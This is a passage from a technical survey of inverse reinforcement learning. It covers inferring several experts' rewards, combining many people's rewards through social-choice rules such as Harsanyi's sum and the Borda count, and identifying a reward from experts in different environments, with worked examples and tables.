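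Their third study concerned a single expert whose aims might change, the operator of the dam at Lake Como in Italy, who has to balance flooding on the shore against the water needs of farms downstream. The researchers treated each year from 1946 to 2010 as one recording and divided the period into consecutive intervals, each with its own weights. They used dynamic programming to find the division that made the recordings most probable. With a single interval, the weights were 0.47 for avoiding floods, 0.34 for meeting demand and 0.19 for avoiding drought.

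With five intervals, the weight on floods was 0.33 from 1960 to 1988 and 0.94 from 1989 to 2002, after a record flood in 1987. From 2003 to 2010, which had several severe droughts, the weight on floods fell to almost zero and the weight on avoiding drought was 0.59. These changes fit the lake's history, but the researchers chose five intervals partly because the result was easy to interpret, and they could not explain why the change came in 1989 rather than 1988. The 0.94 weight is also extreme, and the researchers warn that badly chosen features tend to produce extreme weights, with nearly everything on one feature.

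### How many rewards, and where to start

Adding groups never makes the best fit worse, so the fit alone is not enough to determine how many rewards there are. In practice, extra groups may be easy to recognise because they resemble existing ones. EM produced copies of existing groups in the puddle grid, and on the highway the added groups had weights close to those of existing groups.

A Bayesian alternative lets the number of groups grow with the data. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) credits Choi and Kim (2012) with combining Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process. Under this prior, a new recording joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant. If nine recordings form groups of six and three and the constant is 1, the tenth has a prior probability of 0.6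 of joining the larger group, 0.3 of joining the smaller and 0.1 of starting a new one. The algorithm combines these probabilities with how well each reward explains the recording. The observer does not have to choose k, but the constant still influences how many groups appear.

Ramponi and colleagues note that these methods need much more computation and typically have to solve the decision problem for each candidate reward. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) reduces the computation by clustering inside EM without fully solving every IRL problem in each round. It also resamples the groups to avoid creating too many unlikely ones.

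EM's result depends on where it starts, because it can settle on groups that no small adjustment improves even though a better grouping exists. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, first cluster the recordings by their discounted feature totals and compute the initial rewards from those clusters. They prove that this start is good if the clusters are compact, far apart, and consist mostly of typical recordings from one expert each. With K groups, the first round of EM then changes the assignments by at most

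ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) · 2(K − 1)/(β + K − 1)

on average, where δ is the largest share of other recordings in any cluster and β grows roughly exponentially with the distance between clusters. For K = 2, δ = 0.05 and β = 99, ε is about 0.12, compared with a maximum possible change of 2.

A small ε means that EM has nearly converged, but EM can converge to a poor solution, so a small ε does not guarantee that the learned rewards are close to the true ones. The theorem also requires people with different aims to collect clearly different features. Snoswell and colleagues report that the method still helped in some tests where their assumptions may not have held.

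They also propose a score for comparing a set of learned rewards with the true set. It matches rewards between the two sets, splitting a reward across several matches where necessary, to minimise the return lost by acting on a learned reward instead of the true reward it is matched with. A perfect score means only that matched rewards have the same optimal policies in that environment, so r' would score as well as r.

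Sorting recordings by aim is harder when people with different aims produce the same recording. For example, someone who ignores puddles may happen to miss them all, just like someone who avoids them. According to *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations*, earlier methods fail to learn the underlying rewards from such overlapping demonstrations. The paper proposes a different clustering method and reports better results in experiments.

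### Sorting before learning any reward

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group recordings by behaviour instead of by reward. Their method, CoMI-IRL, trains a neural network to represent each recording as a list of numbers. Two slightly altered versions of the same recording, and segments cut from it, are trained to have similar lists, while different recordings are trained to have dissimilar ones. The method then links each recording to its nearest neighbours, finds groups in the resulting graph, and runs ordinary IRL on each group.

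They tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots, with 100 recordings of each behaviour. The table compares it with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm applied to the raw recordings, and with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns groups and rewards together from a few labelled examples. The first three scores measure agreement with the true groups, where 1 is perfect. K-means and Ess-InfoGAIL were given the correct number of groups, while CoMI-IRL had to infer it. The last column gives the distance between the true rewards and those CoMI-IRL learned with the better of two IRL algorithms, where 0 is perfect.

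| Robot | True groups | K-means | Ess-InfoGAIL | CoMI-IRL | Reward distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

With 12 groups instead of the correct number, Ess-InfoGAIL's agreement scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.62. CoMI-IRL sorted the recordings of three robots perfectly, but its rewards for them were still some distance from the true ones. The distance measure is designed to ignore scale and shaping, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the IRL step. All the recordings came from trained agents, and Mone and colleagues leave tests on real-world data to future work.

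In Reacher, a robot arm moves its fingertip to one of six goals. CoMI-IRL found 12 groups, two for each goal, because it separated movements with the elbow bent upwards from those with it bent downwards. Mone and colleagues consider this an advantage because a user can choose between the two ways of moving. But the true reward depends only on the fingertip, so the method divided experts with the same intention, which grouping by intention is supposed to prevent.

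This division made the learned rewards worse. Their distance from the true rewards was 0.71 when taken separately, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each goal reduced the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which groups share a goal.

Mone and colleagues relate this result to a formulation by Chen and colleagues (2020), in which each person's reward is the sum of a shared task reward and an individual strategy reward. The elbow preference would be part of the strategy reward. The two parts are ambiguous in the same way as the shared reward and the biases in IRLEED, so the observer needs a further assumption to separate them, such as that strategy rewards are small.

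### When a mixture looks like one person

No algorithm can sort recordings that contain too little information. In the equal mix from the first section, half the people want R and half want L. If everyone heads for their preferred room 73% of the time, and the observer places each person in a room and records a single press, the observer can't distinguish the mix from one indifferent person, however many recordings there are.

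Longer recordings can also mislead an observer who only counts the presses in each room. People who want L spend most of their time in L, where they usually press button 1 to stay, and people who want R do the same in R. In the long run, button 1 makes up 61% of the pooled presses in each room, which looks like the behavior of one person who mildly prefers to stay put.

The order of the presses within each recording reveals the mixture. If a person's presses depend only on the room they are in, and the first is equally likely to head for either room wherever they start, then the second heads for the same room as the first half the time. In the mixture, this happens 61% of the time, because the first press is a clue to what the person wants.

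Two presses per recording can show that there is more than one kind of person, but not how each kind behaves or how common it is. The equal mixture gives the same frequencies as one in which a fifth of the people head for R 96% of the time and the rest do so 38% of the time. A third press distinguishes them, because people head for R exactly once in three presses in 29% of recordings from the equal mixture and 35% from the other. If there are two kinds of people who behave differently, the exact frequencies over three presses determine both policies and their shares, but telling these two mixtures apart takes a few hundred recordings.

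Economists have proved similar results for dynamic discrete choice, their term for models of people making a sequence of decisions with later consequences. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) showed that three periods can be enough to recover each type of person's policy and share of the population if everyone faces the same transition probabilities. The result assumes that the observed state takes at least as many values as there are types, and that the types respond to changes in it in sufficiently different ways. If earlier choices also affect the current one directly, six periods can be enough. Recovering the rewards is a further step.

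All of this depends on people keeping the same aim throughout a recording. If everyone in the two rooms chose a new aim at random before each press, their recordings would be the same as an indifferent person's, however long they were. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows the aim to change at every step, but it learns to predict the current aim from observations that accompany each step. Those observations must therefore supply the information that a constant aim would have provided.

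Even if the observer recovers every policy perfectly, each reward is known only up to its own shaping term. For noisily rational experts with known noise levels, the theorem of Cao and colleagues applies to each group separately and leaves one free number per state in each reward. In the two rooms, v(R) − v(L) is unknown for the people who want R and, independently, for the people who want L. The difference between the two rewards therefore contains an arbitrary shaping term, which makes them hard to compare. The observer cannot tell from the recordings alone whether the two groups disagree about the rooms, because the recordings would be the same if the groups differed only in which buttons they liked to press in each room.

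If the observer knows that everyone's reward depends only on the room, v(R) − v(L) must be 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. This result relies on an assumption about the form of the reward, as Σ-GIRL relies on its features. Adding people with other aims cannot replace this assumption, because each new group adds a reward with its own unknown values.

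## From many people's rewards to one

An agent that serves several people must follow one policy, even when the observer has inferred a separate reward for each person. How to combine the rewards depends on why they differ. If the people share a common reward and depart from it at random, the aim is to recover that reward. If they disagree about how much each of several goals matters, there is no common reward to recover, and someone has to decide how much each person's priorities count.

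### Like-minded teachers

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia study teachers whose rewards depart randomly from a shared true reward. A true weight vector w\* gives the worth of each known feature. Teacher i has the weights wᵢ = w\* + ηᵢ, where the ηᵢ are independent draws from one distribution, and acts optimally for wᵢ. The observer sees one recording from each teacher. Noothigattu and colleagues compare this model with John Rawls's idea that people share a moral grammar but apply it imperfectly, as fluent speakers make slips.

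IRLEED also gives each person a perceived reward of this form, but Noothigattu and colleagues don't estimate anyone's deviation. They pool the recordings and look for a policy whose feature expectations μ match the teachers' average. Returns depend only on μ, so this policy earns about the same return as the *uniform mixture*, which picks a teacher at random and does what that teacher does. The same is true of the policy that maximum-entropy IRL learns from pooled recordings.

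This step works for any set of teachers, like-minded or not. With two features and γ = 0.9, the guarantee requires about 53,000 teachers for 95% confidence that the two returns differ by at most 1. In the paper's simulations, though, 50 teachers were enough to make the returns nearly identical.

Like-mindedness matters for how good the mixture is. Under a teacher's own weights, the teacher's policy πᵢ is at least as good as the truly best policy π\*. Under w\*, it can therefore fall short by at most ηᵢ·(μ(πᵢ) − μ(π\*)). If every feature lies between −1 and 1, no entry of the difference in brackets exceeds 2/(1 − γ), so the average shortfall is at most

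2dσ/(1 − γ),

where d is the number of features and σ is the typical (root-mean-square) deviation of a weight. Noothigattu and colleagues state a longer expression, which for Gaussian noise is also proportional to dσ. More teachers don't reduce the shortfall, because the mixture always includes teachers with poor policies. In a simulated sailing problem with ten features and true weights between −1 and 1, the mixture's return fell from 14.27 at σ = 0.5 to 9.84 at σ = 1.

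One of the paper's examples, retold here with racing drivers, shows what the mixture can miss. A team has three strategies, which differ in speed and in how well they preserve the tyres. The true weight on each feature is 1, and the drivers' weights vary around it with a standard deviation of 2.

| Strategy | Speed | Tyre care | True value | Drivers who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 21% |
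| Aggressive | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Cautious | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 39% |

The balanced strategy is best, but most drivers overrate one feature enough to prefer an extreme. Copying a random driver earns 0.61 on average, and the most common choices earn 0.5.

An observer who knows the distribution of the noise can do better by searching for the weights that would produce these percentages. Noothigattu and colleagues give an algorithm for this when the environment has a single state. They tested it on this example with 500 simulated teachers, and it found the balanced strategy nearly every time, even at noise levels where the most common choice was always wrong.

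But no algorithm can do this in general. Suppose there are six features in three pairs, and the true reward depends on only one pair. Noothigattu and colleagues arrange the features so that each pair makes a different action the balanced one, and a third of the teachers choose each action whichever pair matters. The recordings then look the same in all three cases, even with unlimited data. Any algorithm must give at least one action a probability of a third or less, and if that action is the best one, the algorithm does no better than the uniform mixture. Such a problem exists for every continuous noise distribution that is independent and identical across weights.

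### A population in two camps

Now suppose that half the drivers care only about speed, with weights (2, 0), and the other half care only about tyres, with weights (0, 2). The average is still (1, 1), and the bound on the shortfall still holds because it depends only on the size of the deviations. Each weight deviates from the average by 1, compared with a typical deviation of 2 for the drivers in the table, so by this measure the two groups agree more than those drivers do.

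Every driver now chooses an extreme strategy. A policy that matches their average features can be aggressive in half the races and cautious in the other half. Each driver then values half the races at 2 and the rest at −1, for an average of 0.5. Every driver would value the balanced strategy at 1 in every race, but none of the recordings show it.

The algorithm that looks for a common reward makes a worse mistake. Nobody chose the balanced strategy, which has the highest total of the two features. If the algorithm assumes Gaussian noise, it fits these choices best by setting the true weights far below zero, which implies that speed and tyre care are both bad. The fit becomes almost perfect as the weights fall, so it gives no warning that the premise is wrong.

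An observer who inferred each driver's weights separately and then averaged them would find the balanced strategy. But that strategy would be a compromise between two aims rather than an aim that all the drivers shared.

### What one person's choice shows about a trade-off

If the disagreement is real, the observer can describe it with a multi-objective model. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out a version in which the experts share the features and the environment, but each has private weights. The observer can use multi-objective IRL to try to infer those weights.

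An optimal choice usually narrows the weights only to a range. Suppose a driver's weights are positive and add up to 1, with w on speed. The aggressive strategy is worth 1.5w − 0.5, the balanced one 0.5 and the cautious one 1 − 1.5w. If the driver chooses the balanced strategy, w could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes, each policy's value is a linear function of the weights, so the best choice changes only where two lines cross. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses these crossing points, known as corner weights, to assign weights to demonstrations.

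If the weights need not add up to 1, the possible weight vectors form a cone. It contains every w for which

w·(μ(π) − μ(π')) ≥ 0

for all other policies π', where π is the policy the driver chose. Multiplying w by a positive number keeps it in the cone, and so does adding two vectors that are already there.

The range is wide because the driver has only three options. A driver who can choose any braking point, like the one in the previous section, reveals an exact ratio. So does a driver who is indifferent between the balanced and aggressive strategies, because that driver's w must be 2/3. A noisily rational driver's choice frequencies also determine the ratio.

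These ranges can be too wide to settle a joint decision, even when everyone's weights count equally. If one driver chooses the balanced strategy and another the aggressive one, their average w lies between 1/2 and 5/6. The balanced strategy is best for that average if it is below 2/3, and the aggressive one if it is above. The observer would need to offer the drivers further options to find out which strategy is best.

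The weights also depend on the unit of each feature. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate reward for each value from comparisons, and proves under its assumptions that each learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant factor. If that factor doubles the reward for speed, the weight on speed must be half as large to describe the same person.

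### Adding rewards without a common scale

The simplest way to serve several people is to add up their rewards and maximise the total. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one person's reward can change which policy maximises the total, even though it does not change that person's behaviour.

In the two-room example, suppose Ana prefers R, while Ben and Cleo prefer L. Each person's reward depends only on the room. Ana presses the button for her preferred room 95% of the time, and Ben and Cleo each press the button for theirs 73% of the time. An agent that serves all three starts in L and can either stay there or move to R and stay there.

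| Person | Preferred room | Reward per step there, if everyone's noise level is 0.5 | Reward per step there, if everyone cares equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | R | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | L | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | L | 1 | 1 |
| Best room for the total | | R (3 against 2) | L (2 against 1) |

Both columns fit the recordings. In the last column, Ana cares no more than the others, but her choices are a third as noisy. An observer who assumes the same noise level for everyone reads her consistency as strong feeling and lets her outvote two people. Standard models of comparisons have the same effect, because they usually don't include a separate noise level for each person. Someone who chooses carefully or has more practice with the buttons therefore gets more influence.

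Alamdari and colleagues mention another convention, which rescales each person's returns so that their worst policy counts 0 and their best counts 1. This gives L the higher total. But it assumes that the difference between best and worst is equally important to everyone, and it makes the result depend on which options exist. Suppose the environment also has a third room. Ben and Cleo each get 1 per step in L, 0 in R and −9 in the new room, while Ana is indifferent between the new room and L. Going to R now counts 0.9 for Ben and for Cleo, so the total is 2.8 for R and 2 for L, and the agent should go to R instead of L even though it will never enter the new room.

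Alamdari and colleagues prefer methods that use only the order in which each person ranks the policies. Because there are infinitely many policies, they measure a policy's rank by the fraction of all policies that the person likes less. One of their methods, the proportional veto core, lets any group veto a fraction of the policies equal to the group's share of the people. In the two rooms, suppose the agent moves to R with probability p at the start and otherwise stays in L. Ana can veto every p below 1/3, and Ben and Cleo together can veto every p above it, so the agent goes to R with probability 1/3. Positive rescaling of anyone's reward doesn't change this result, but a minority that would suffer terribly has no more power than an equally large one with a mild preference.

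### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The best-known argument for adding rewards comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), whose *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* derived a social welfare function that is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem assumes that each person, and the planner who acts for them, ranks lotteries by expected utility. It also assumes unanimity, meaning that the planner prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone else does. A coin toss between two policies gives each person the average of their utilities from the two policies, and it must do the same for the planner, so a planner whose utility depends only on the individuals' utilities has to use a weighted sum.

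*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the result to reinforcement learning, where the set of possible trajectories may be infinite. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion holds approximately when the assumptions nearly hold.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights. Tripling Ana's utility and dividing her weight by three gives the same total, so her weight has no meaning until someone fixes the unit of her utility. Harsanyi wrote that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information is available about the individuals. As Ana's case shows, recordings alone don't provide enough information.

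Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes that utilities are comparable if they share a unit, such as a good for which an extra amount t raises each person's utility by exactly t. It shows that several well-known rules add up utilities that are comparable in this sense, and differ only in the unit. These include Harsanyi's sum; the rule that rescales everyone's utility to between 0 and 1 before adding; and the Nash rule, which multiplies the rescaled utilities (in effect adding their logarithms).

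The choice of unit changes the decision. With only the two original rooms, the rescaled sum always keeps the agent in L. The Nash rule maximises p(1 − p)², so it sends the agent to R a third of the time. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their units measure what people feel. They say that choosing among several possible units requires further economic or normative considerations.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem also needs people to agree about probabilities, and that different discount factors cause a further difficulty. Suppose one person has γ = 0.9 and another has γ = 0.5, and their rewards count equally today. Ten steps later, the patient person's reward counts about 357 times as much as the other's. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express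 this, because the right balance depends on how much time has passed.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Often nobody chooses a rule for combining people's rewards, because the training data don't record who gave which answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for any information that affects the answers but is missing from the data. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a chatbot's responses and a model learns a single utility from the comparisons. The usual method turns the difference in utility between two responses into the probability that a person prefers one to the other, with the same formula that T-REX applies to ranked recordings.

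They prove that if people compare random pairs and there is unlimited data, the learned utility ranks the options by their *Borda count*. This is the probability that an option beats another, averaged over the other options and over everyone who might be answering. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. On average, B beats the alternatives 70% of the time, A 60% and C 20%. The model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A. If C had never been in the data, the model would have ranked A first.

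The majority can exploit this by falsely ranking B last, which lowers B's average to 40% and makes A win. The dependence on C is also hard to avoid. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the general lesson of Arrow's impossibility theorem is that a rule for combining rankings must either let other options affect the choice between two options or give some people the power to dictate or veto the result.

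The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers an option. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility if the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 on average, but only 20% of the comparisons favour it. If the gain were 1 instead of 10, the average would be −0.6 and the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data.

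They show that pooling does recover the order of the average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across options, under a mild further condition. The drivers in the table don't quite satisfy this, because one driver's deviations affect all three strategies, but comparisons would still identify the best strategy. Although only 21% of drivers choose the balanced strategy, 59% prefer it to the aggressive one and 59% to the cautious one.

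*Distributional Preference Learning* also proposes detecting hidden context by learning a range of possible utilities for each response instead of one number. The paper tests this on a dataset in which people had judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The learned averages explained 89% and 77% of the variation in utility when one version of the method trained on each part separately, but only 53% when it trained on both. Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate of their utility also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The best version ranked the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for standard training. Using the pessimistic estimate is another rule for combining people's preferences, one that favours responses nobody strongly dislikes.

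Later work tries to recover more from people who disagree. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) keeps Harsanyi's average as its goal, but aims to recover only the order in which that average ranks the options. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns one reward for each value, such as speed or safety, and groups people into clusters, each with its own weights on those values. It then trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, so one agent can act for any cluster.

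Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let a person answer that two options are incomparable. For example, someone comparing the aggressive and balanced strategies might say that one is better for speed, the other is better for tyres, and neither is better overall. The model makes this answer more likely when the differences between the options vary more from one objective to another. It learns a reward with several dimensions, but the observer has to know the number of objectives beforehand. The researchers also prove that any model meeting some natural requirements has a non-convex training loss, which makes the best fit harder to find.

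### One reward or several

There is a good case for using a single reward, which specifies what the agent should do in every situation and can be optimised with standard algorithms. A weighted sum of people's rewards also doesn't exclude any Pareto optimal policy (one for which no other policy is better for someone and worse for nobody) if the transition probabilities are the same for everyone. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that each such policy then maximises some sum with positive weights. If people are like-minded, averaging their rewards could also reduce errors.

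But a policy can maximise a sum of rewards without being the only policy that does. In the two rooms, going to R a third of the time maximises the total only if Ana's rescaled reward counts twice as much as Ben's or Cleo's. With those weights, every value of p gives the same total, so an agent that maximises the total has no reason to choose 1/3. To share its time fairly, an agent needs the separate rewards or some other record of what each person wants.

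Keeping a separate reward for each person also keeps the learned rewards distinct from the decision about how to combine them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) estimates a reward for each party from comparisons and leaves the choice of welfare function as a separate, normative step. A team that changes its mind about the weights can compute a new policy without collecting new data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even those who accept Harsanyi's sum as an ideal may often do better with other rules in practice.

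There is a stronger case for keeping several rewards until a decision requires one, because the observer can combine them later but can't recover them from the combined reward. The two camps of drivers have average weights of (1, 1), the same as a team in which everyone values speed and tyres equally. Only the separate weights show that a new strategy that gains speed but wears the tyres more would please half the drivers and upset the rest.

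Each person's reward still contains its own unknown shaping term, and a weighted sum of the rewards contains one too, because a weighted sum of shaping terms is another shaping term. So if someone swaps the buttons in the two rooms, the agent can go to the wrong room even if everyone has agreed on the weights.

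## The same reward observed in several environments

Every demonstrator so far has acted in one fixed environment. In the two-room example, the observer could not determine d = v(R) − v(L), how much more it is worth to be in R than in L, from rankings of policies, bounds on shortfall, noisier experts or experts with other aims. If someone swaps the buttons while the expert keeps the same reward, the observer gets a second set of equations, in which the shaping term has a different form.

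### One free number for each state

With n states and k actions, a reward table has nk entries. In each state, the noisily rational expert's action probabilities add up to 1, so they provide only k − 1 independent numbers, or n(k − 1) across all states. The remaining n unknowns are the freely chosen values v(s) in the theorem of Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, where the reward can also vary in places the expert never reaches.

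An algorithm that returns a single reward from one environment therefore has to choose a v, whether or not its designers intended this. Cao and colleagues point out that a common form of maximum-entropy IRL in effect makes v constant, which treats the expert as short-sighted. In the two rooms, a constant v makes d 0, so the algorithm returns r' plus a constant, and this reward fails after the exchange.

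### Two sets of equations for one reward

Suppose two experts share the reward r and the noise level λ but act in different environments. Let T_a be the transition matrix for action a in the first environment and U_a the one in the second. As with the two noise levels, the theorem gives one expression for r(·,a) from each expert. Setting them equal gives, for every action a,

(I − γ₁T_a)v₁ − (I − γ₂U_a)v₂ = λ log π₂(a|·) − λ log π₁(a|·).

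The observer knows the right-hand side. With different matrices on the left, the equations can determine v₁ and v₂ separately, not just their difference.

There are |S| equations for each action and 2|S| unknowns. Rolland and colleagues stack the blocks

[ I − γ₁T_a   I − γ₂U_a ]

for all actions into one matrix, and prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. (The change of sign in the second block does not affect the rank.) The rank can never reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward shifts both value functions and changes neither policy.

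Cao and colleagues had earlier stated an equivalent condition, that no shaping term except a constant is possible in both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also gives this interpretation. But checking this condition directly means considering every pair of value functions, whereas any numerical package can compute a rank.

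For the two rooms before and after the exchange, with γ = 0.5 throughout, the stacked matrix is:

| Button and room | v₁(L) | v₁(R) | v₂(L) | v₂(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in L | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 in R | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 in L | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 in R | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two, and this is their only dependency, so the rank is 3. This equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the exchange is enough. If the observer had watched the original rooms twice, the right half of the matrix would repeat the left half, and the rank would be 2.

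To find the reward, write d₁ and d₂ for the difference in value between R and L before and after the exchange. The expert heads for R 73% of the time in both cases, with λ = 0.5. The theorem then gives two expressions for how much more each button earns in R than in L:

| Button | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.5d₁ | −0.5 + 1.5d₂ |
| 2 | −0.5 + 1.5d₁ | 0.5 + 0.5d₂ |

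The reward is the same before and after the exchange, so the two expressions in each row must be equal. The only solution is d₁ = d₂ = 1, so both buttons earn 1 more in R than in L. This is the true reward, up to a constant. The other candidate, r', fits the first recordings perfectly but predicts that the expert will press button 1 in L only 27% of the time after the exchange.

### A change in patience

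The observer could watch a more patient person with the same reward in the same rooms instead of exchanging the buttons. With γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.9, the rank is also 3. Under the true reward, the benefit of going to R comes later, so it matters more to a patient person. The gap rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the person presses the right button 86% of the time instead of 73%. Under r', the right button gives its reward immediately, so patience makes no difference and the figure stays at 73%.

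For two discount factors in one environment, Rolland and colleagues simplify the condition. Any function of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action must be constant. In other words, the agent must be able to influence everything about the state that could matter. They note that this is also the condition for identifying a reward from a single expert when the reward is known not to depend on the action.

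A deadline can have a similar effect even with one expert in one environment. Cao and colleagues, generalising a 2021 result for deterministic environments, consider an expert with a fixed number of steps whose reward is the same at each one. Suppose that nothing of value follows the last step in the two rooms. The true reward then gives no reason to prefer either button at that step, so the expert presses each half the time, while r' still predicts 73%. The choice one step earlier shows how much more the last step is worth in R than in L. Two steps are therefore enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the observer sees many episodes and knows when each one ends.

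Rolland and colleagues tested the rank condition on randomly generated transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35, as required, for all 100 random seeds. This suggests that two unrelated environments usually differ enough to meet the condition, at least when neither has any special structure.

They also tried a grid of 100 squares where the reward depended on the square and the direction of movement, with a penalty of 30 for moving right and none for moving up. A random step replaced the intended one 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. They recovered the reward up to a constant, and did so again when the environments differed only in the discount factor. Because the algorithm received the exact policies and transition probabilities, these experiments test the algebra and not how well the method works with limited data.

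### What the expert cannot influence

Some environments have features that no agent can affect, such as the weather. Economists call these *exogenous* variables. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, one that depends only on its own previous value, then no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

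Suppose the two rooms have a window, and the expert gets an extra 5 on every sunny day. The expert can't affect the weather, so the extra reward adds the same amount to the return of every policy. The expert therefore presses the same buttons as someone indifferent to the weather, and the observer can add a separate constant to the reward for each kind of weather without contradicting the observed behavior.

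This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather remains outside the agent's control. It would matter if the new environment had a third button that took the agent somewhere sunny, because the observer wouldn't know whether pressing it was worthwhile.

In practice, two environments may leave much more of the reward undetermined than these constants. Rolland and colleagues used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state is the firm's capital and productivity, and productivity changes independently of what the firm does. With 20 levels of each there are 400 states, so identification needs a rank of 799. The two environments differed only in how much productivity fluctuates, and the rank was 552.

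That leaves 247 unknowns besides the overall constant. Separate constants for the 20 productivity levels account for only 19 of them. Another 19 arise because investment turns into capital in the same way in both environments, so any shaping term that depends only on capital fits both experts. The rest presumably arise from other similarities between the two environments.

### Known features

Restricting the form of the reward can remove all these unknowns. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer has to rule out only the shaping terms that are also weighted sums of those features. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant if and only if no non-constant weighted sum of the features is a shaping term in both environments.

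The experiment on the investment model used three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The matrix has two columns for each state and one for each feature, 803 in total, and its rank was also 803. The observer can then recover the reward exactly, including the constant, because no combination of the three features gives the same value everywhere. However, this result depends on the features being correct. The output feature includes the curvature of the firm's production function, which the experiment set to its true value but an analyst would have to estimate in practice.

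### Predicting behaviour in a third environment

Someone who only wants to train an agent for a particular new environment can tolerate some ambiguity in the reward, such as the weather constants. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments *generalise* to a third if every reward compatible with the experts in the first two leads to an optimal policy in the third, where "optimal" includes the entropy bonus.

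This happens exactly when every shaping term that is possible in both observed environments is also possible in the third. To check this, the observer adds the third environment to the stacked matrix, which introduces |S| new unknowns, and confirms that the rank rises by exactly |S|. If it rises by more, a third expert would reveal something new about the reward, and some reward that fits the first two experts would give the wrong policy in the third environment.

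In the investment model, the condition held for a third environment where productivity fluctuated much more (a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 in the first two). An observer could therefore predict how the firm would invest there, despite the 247 unknowns.

A windy version of the grid needed more experts. Its state included one of four wind directions, which the agent could not influence, and the wind pushed the agent one extra step. Adding experts who acted under different wind distributions reduced the ambiguity in the reward until there were four, and a fifth did not reduce it further. The reward learned from four experts still differed from the true one by more than a constant, but it gave the right policy under a wind distribution the observer had not seen. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed is related to the number of wind directions.

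Observing experts with two different discount factors is not always enough to predict how an expert with a third would act in the same environment. It is enough if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent is equally likely to end up in any given state whether it takes that action before or after another. An action that leaves the agent where it is always meets this condition. When no action does, the prediction can fail, and Rolland and colleagues give a counterexample with three states and two actions. But the condition is not necessary, since two discount factors were enough in their grid, where moves do not quite commute because of the edges.

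### How different is different enough?

The rank test is pass-or-fail, and two environments can pass it while being almost the same. In the two rooms, any change in where the buttons lead raises the rank to 3. Suppose the only change is that button 2 fails 1% of the time. Under the true reward, the expert then presses the right button 73.01% of the time, compared with 73.11% under r'. The observer would need about 800,000 presses for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

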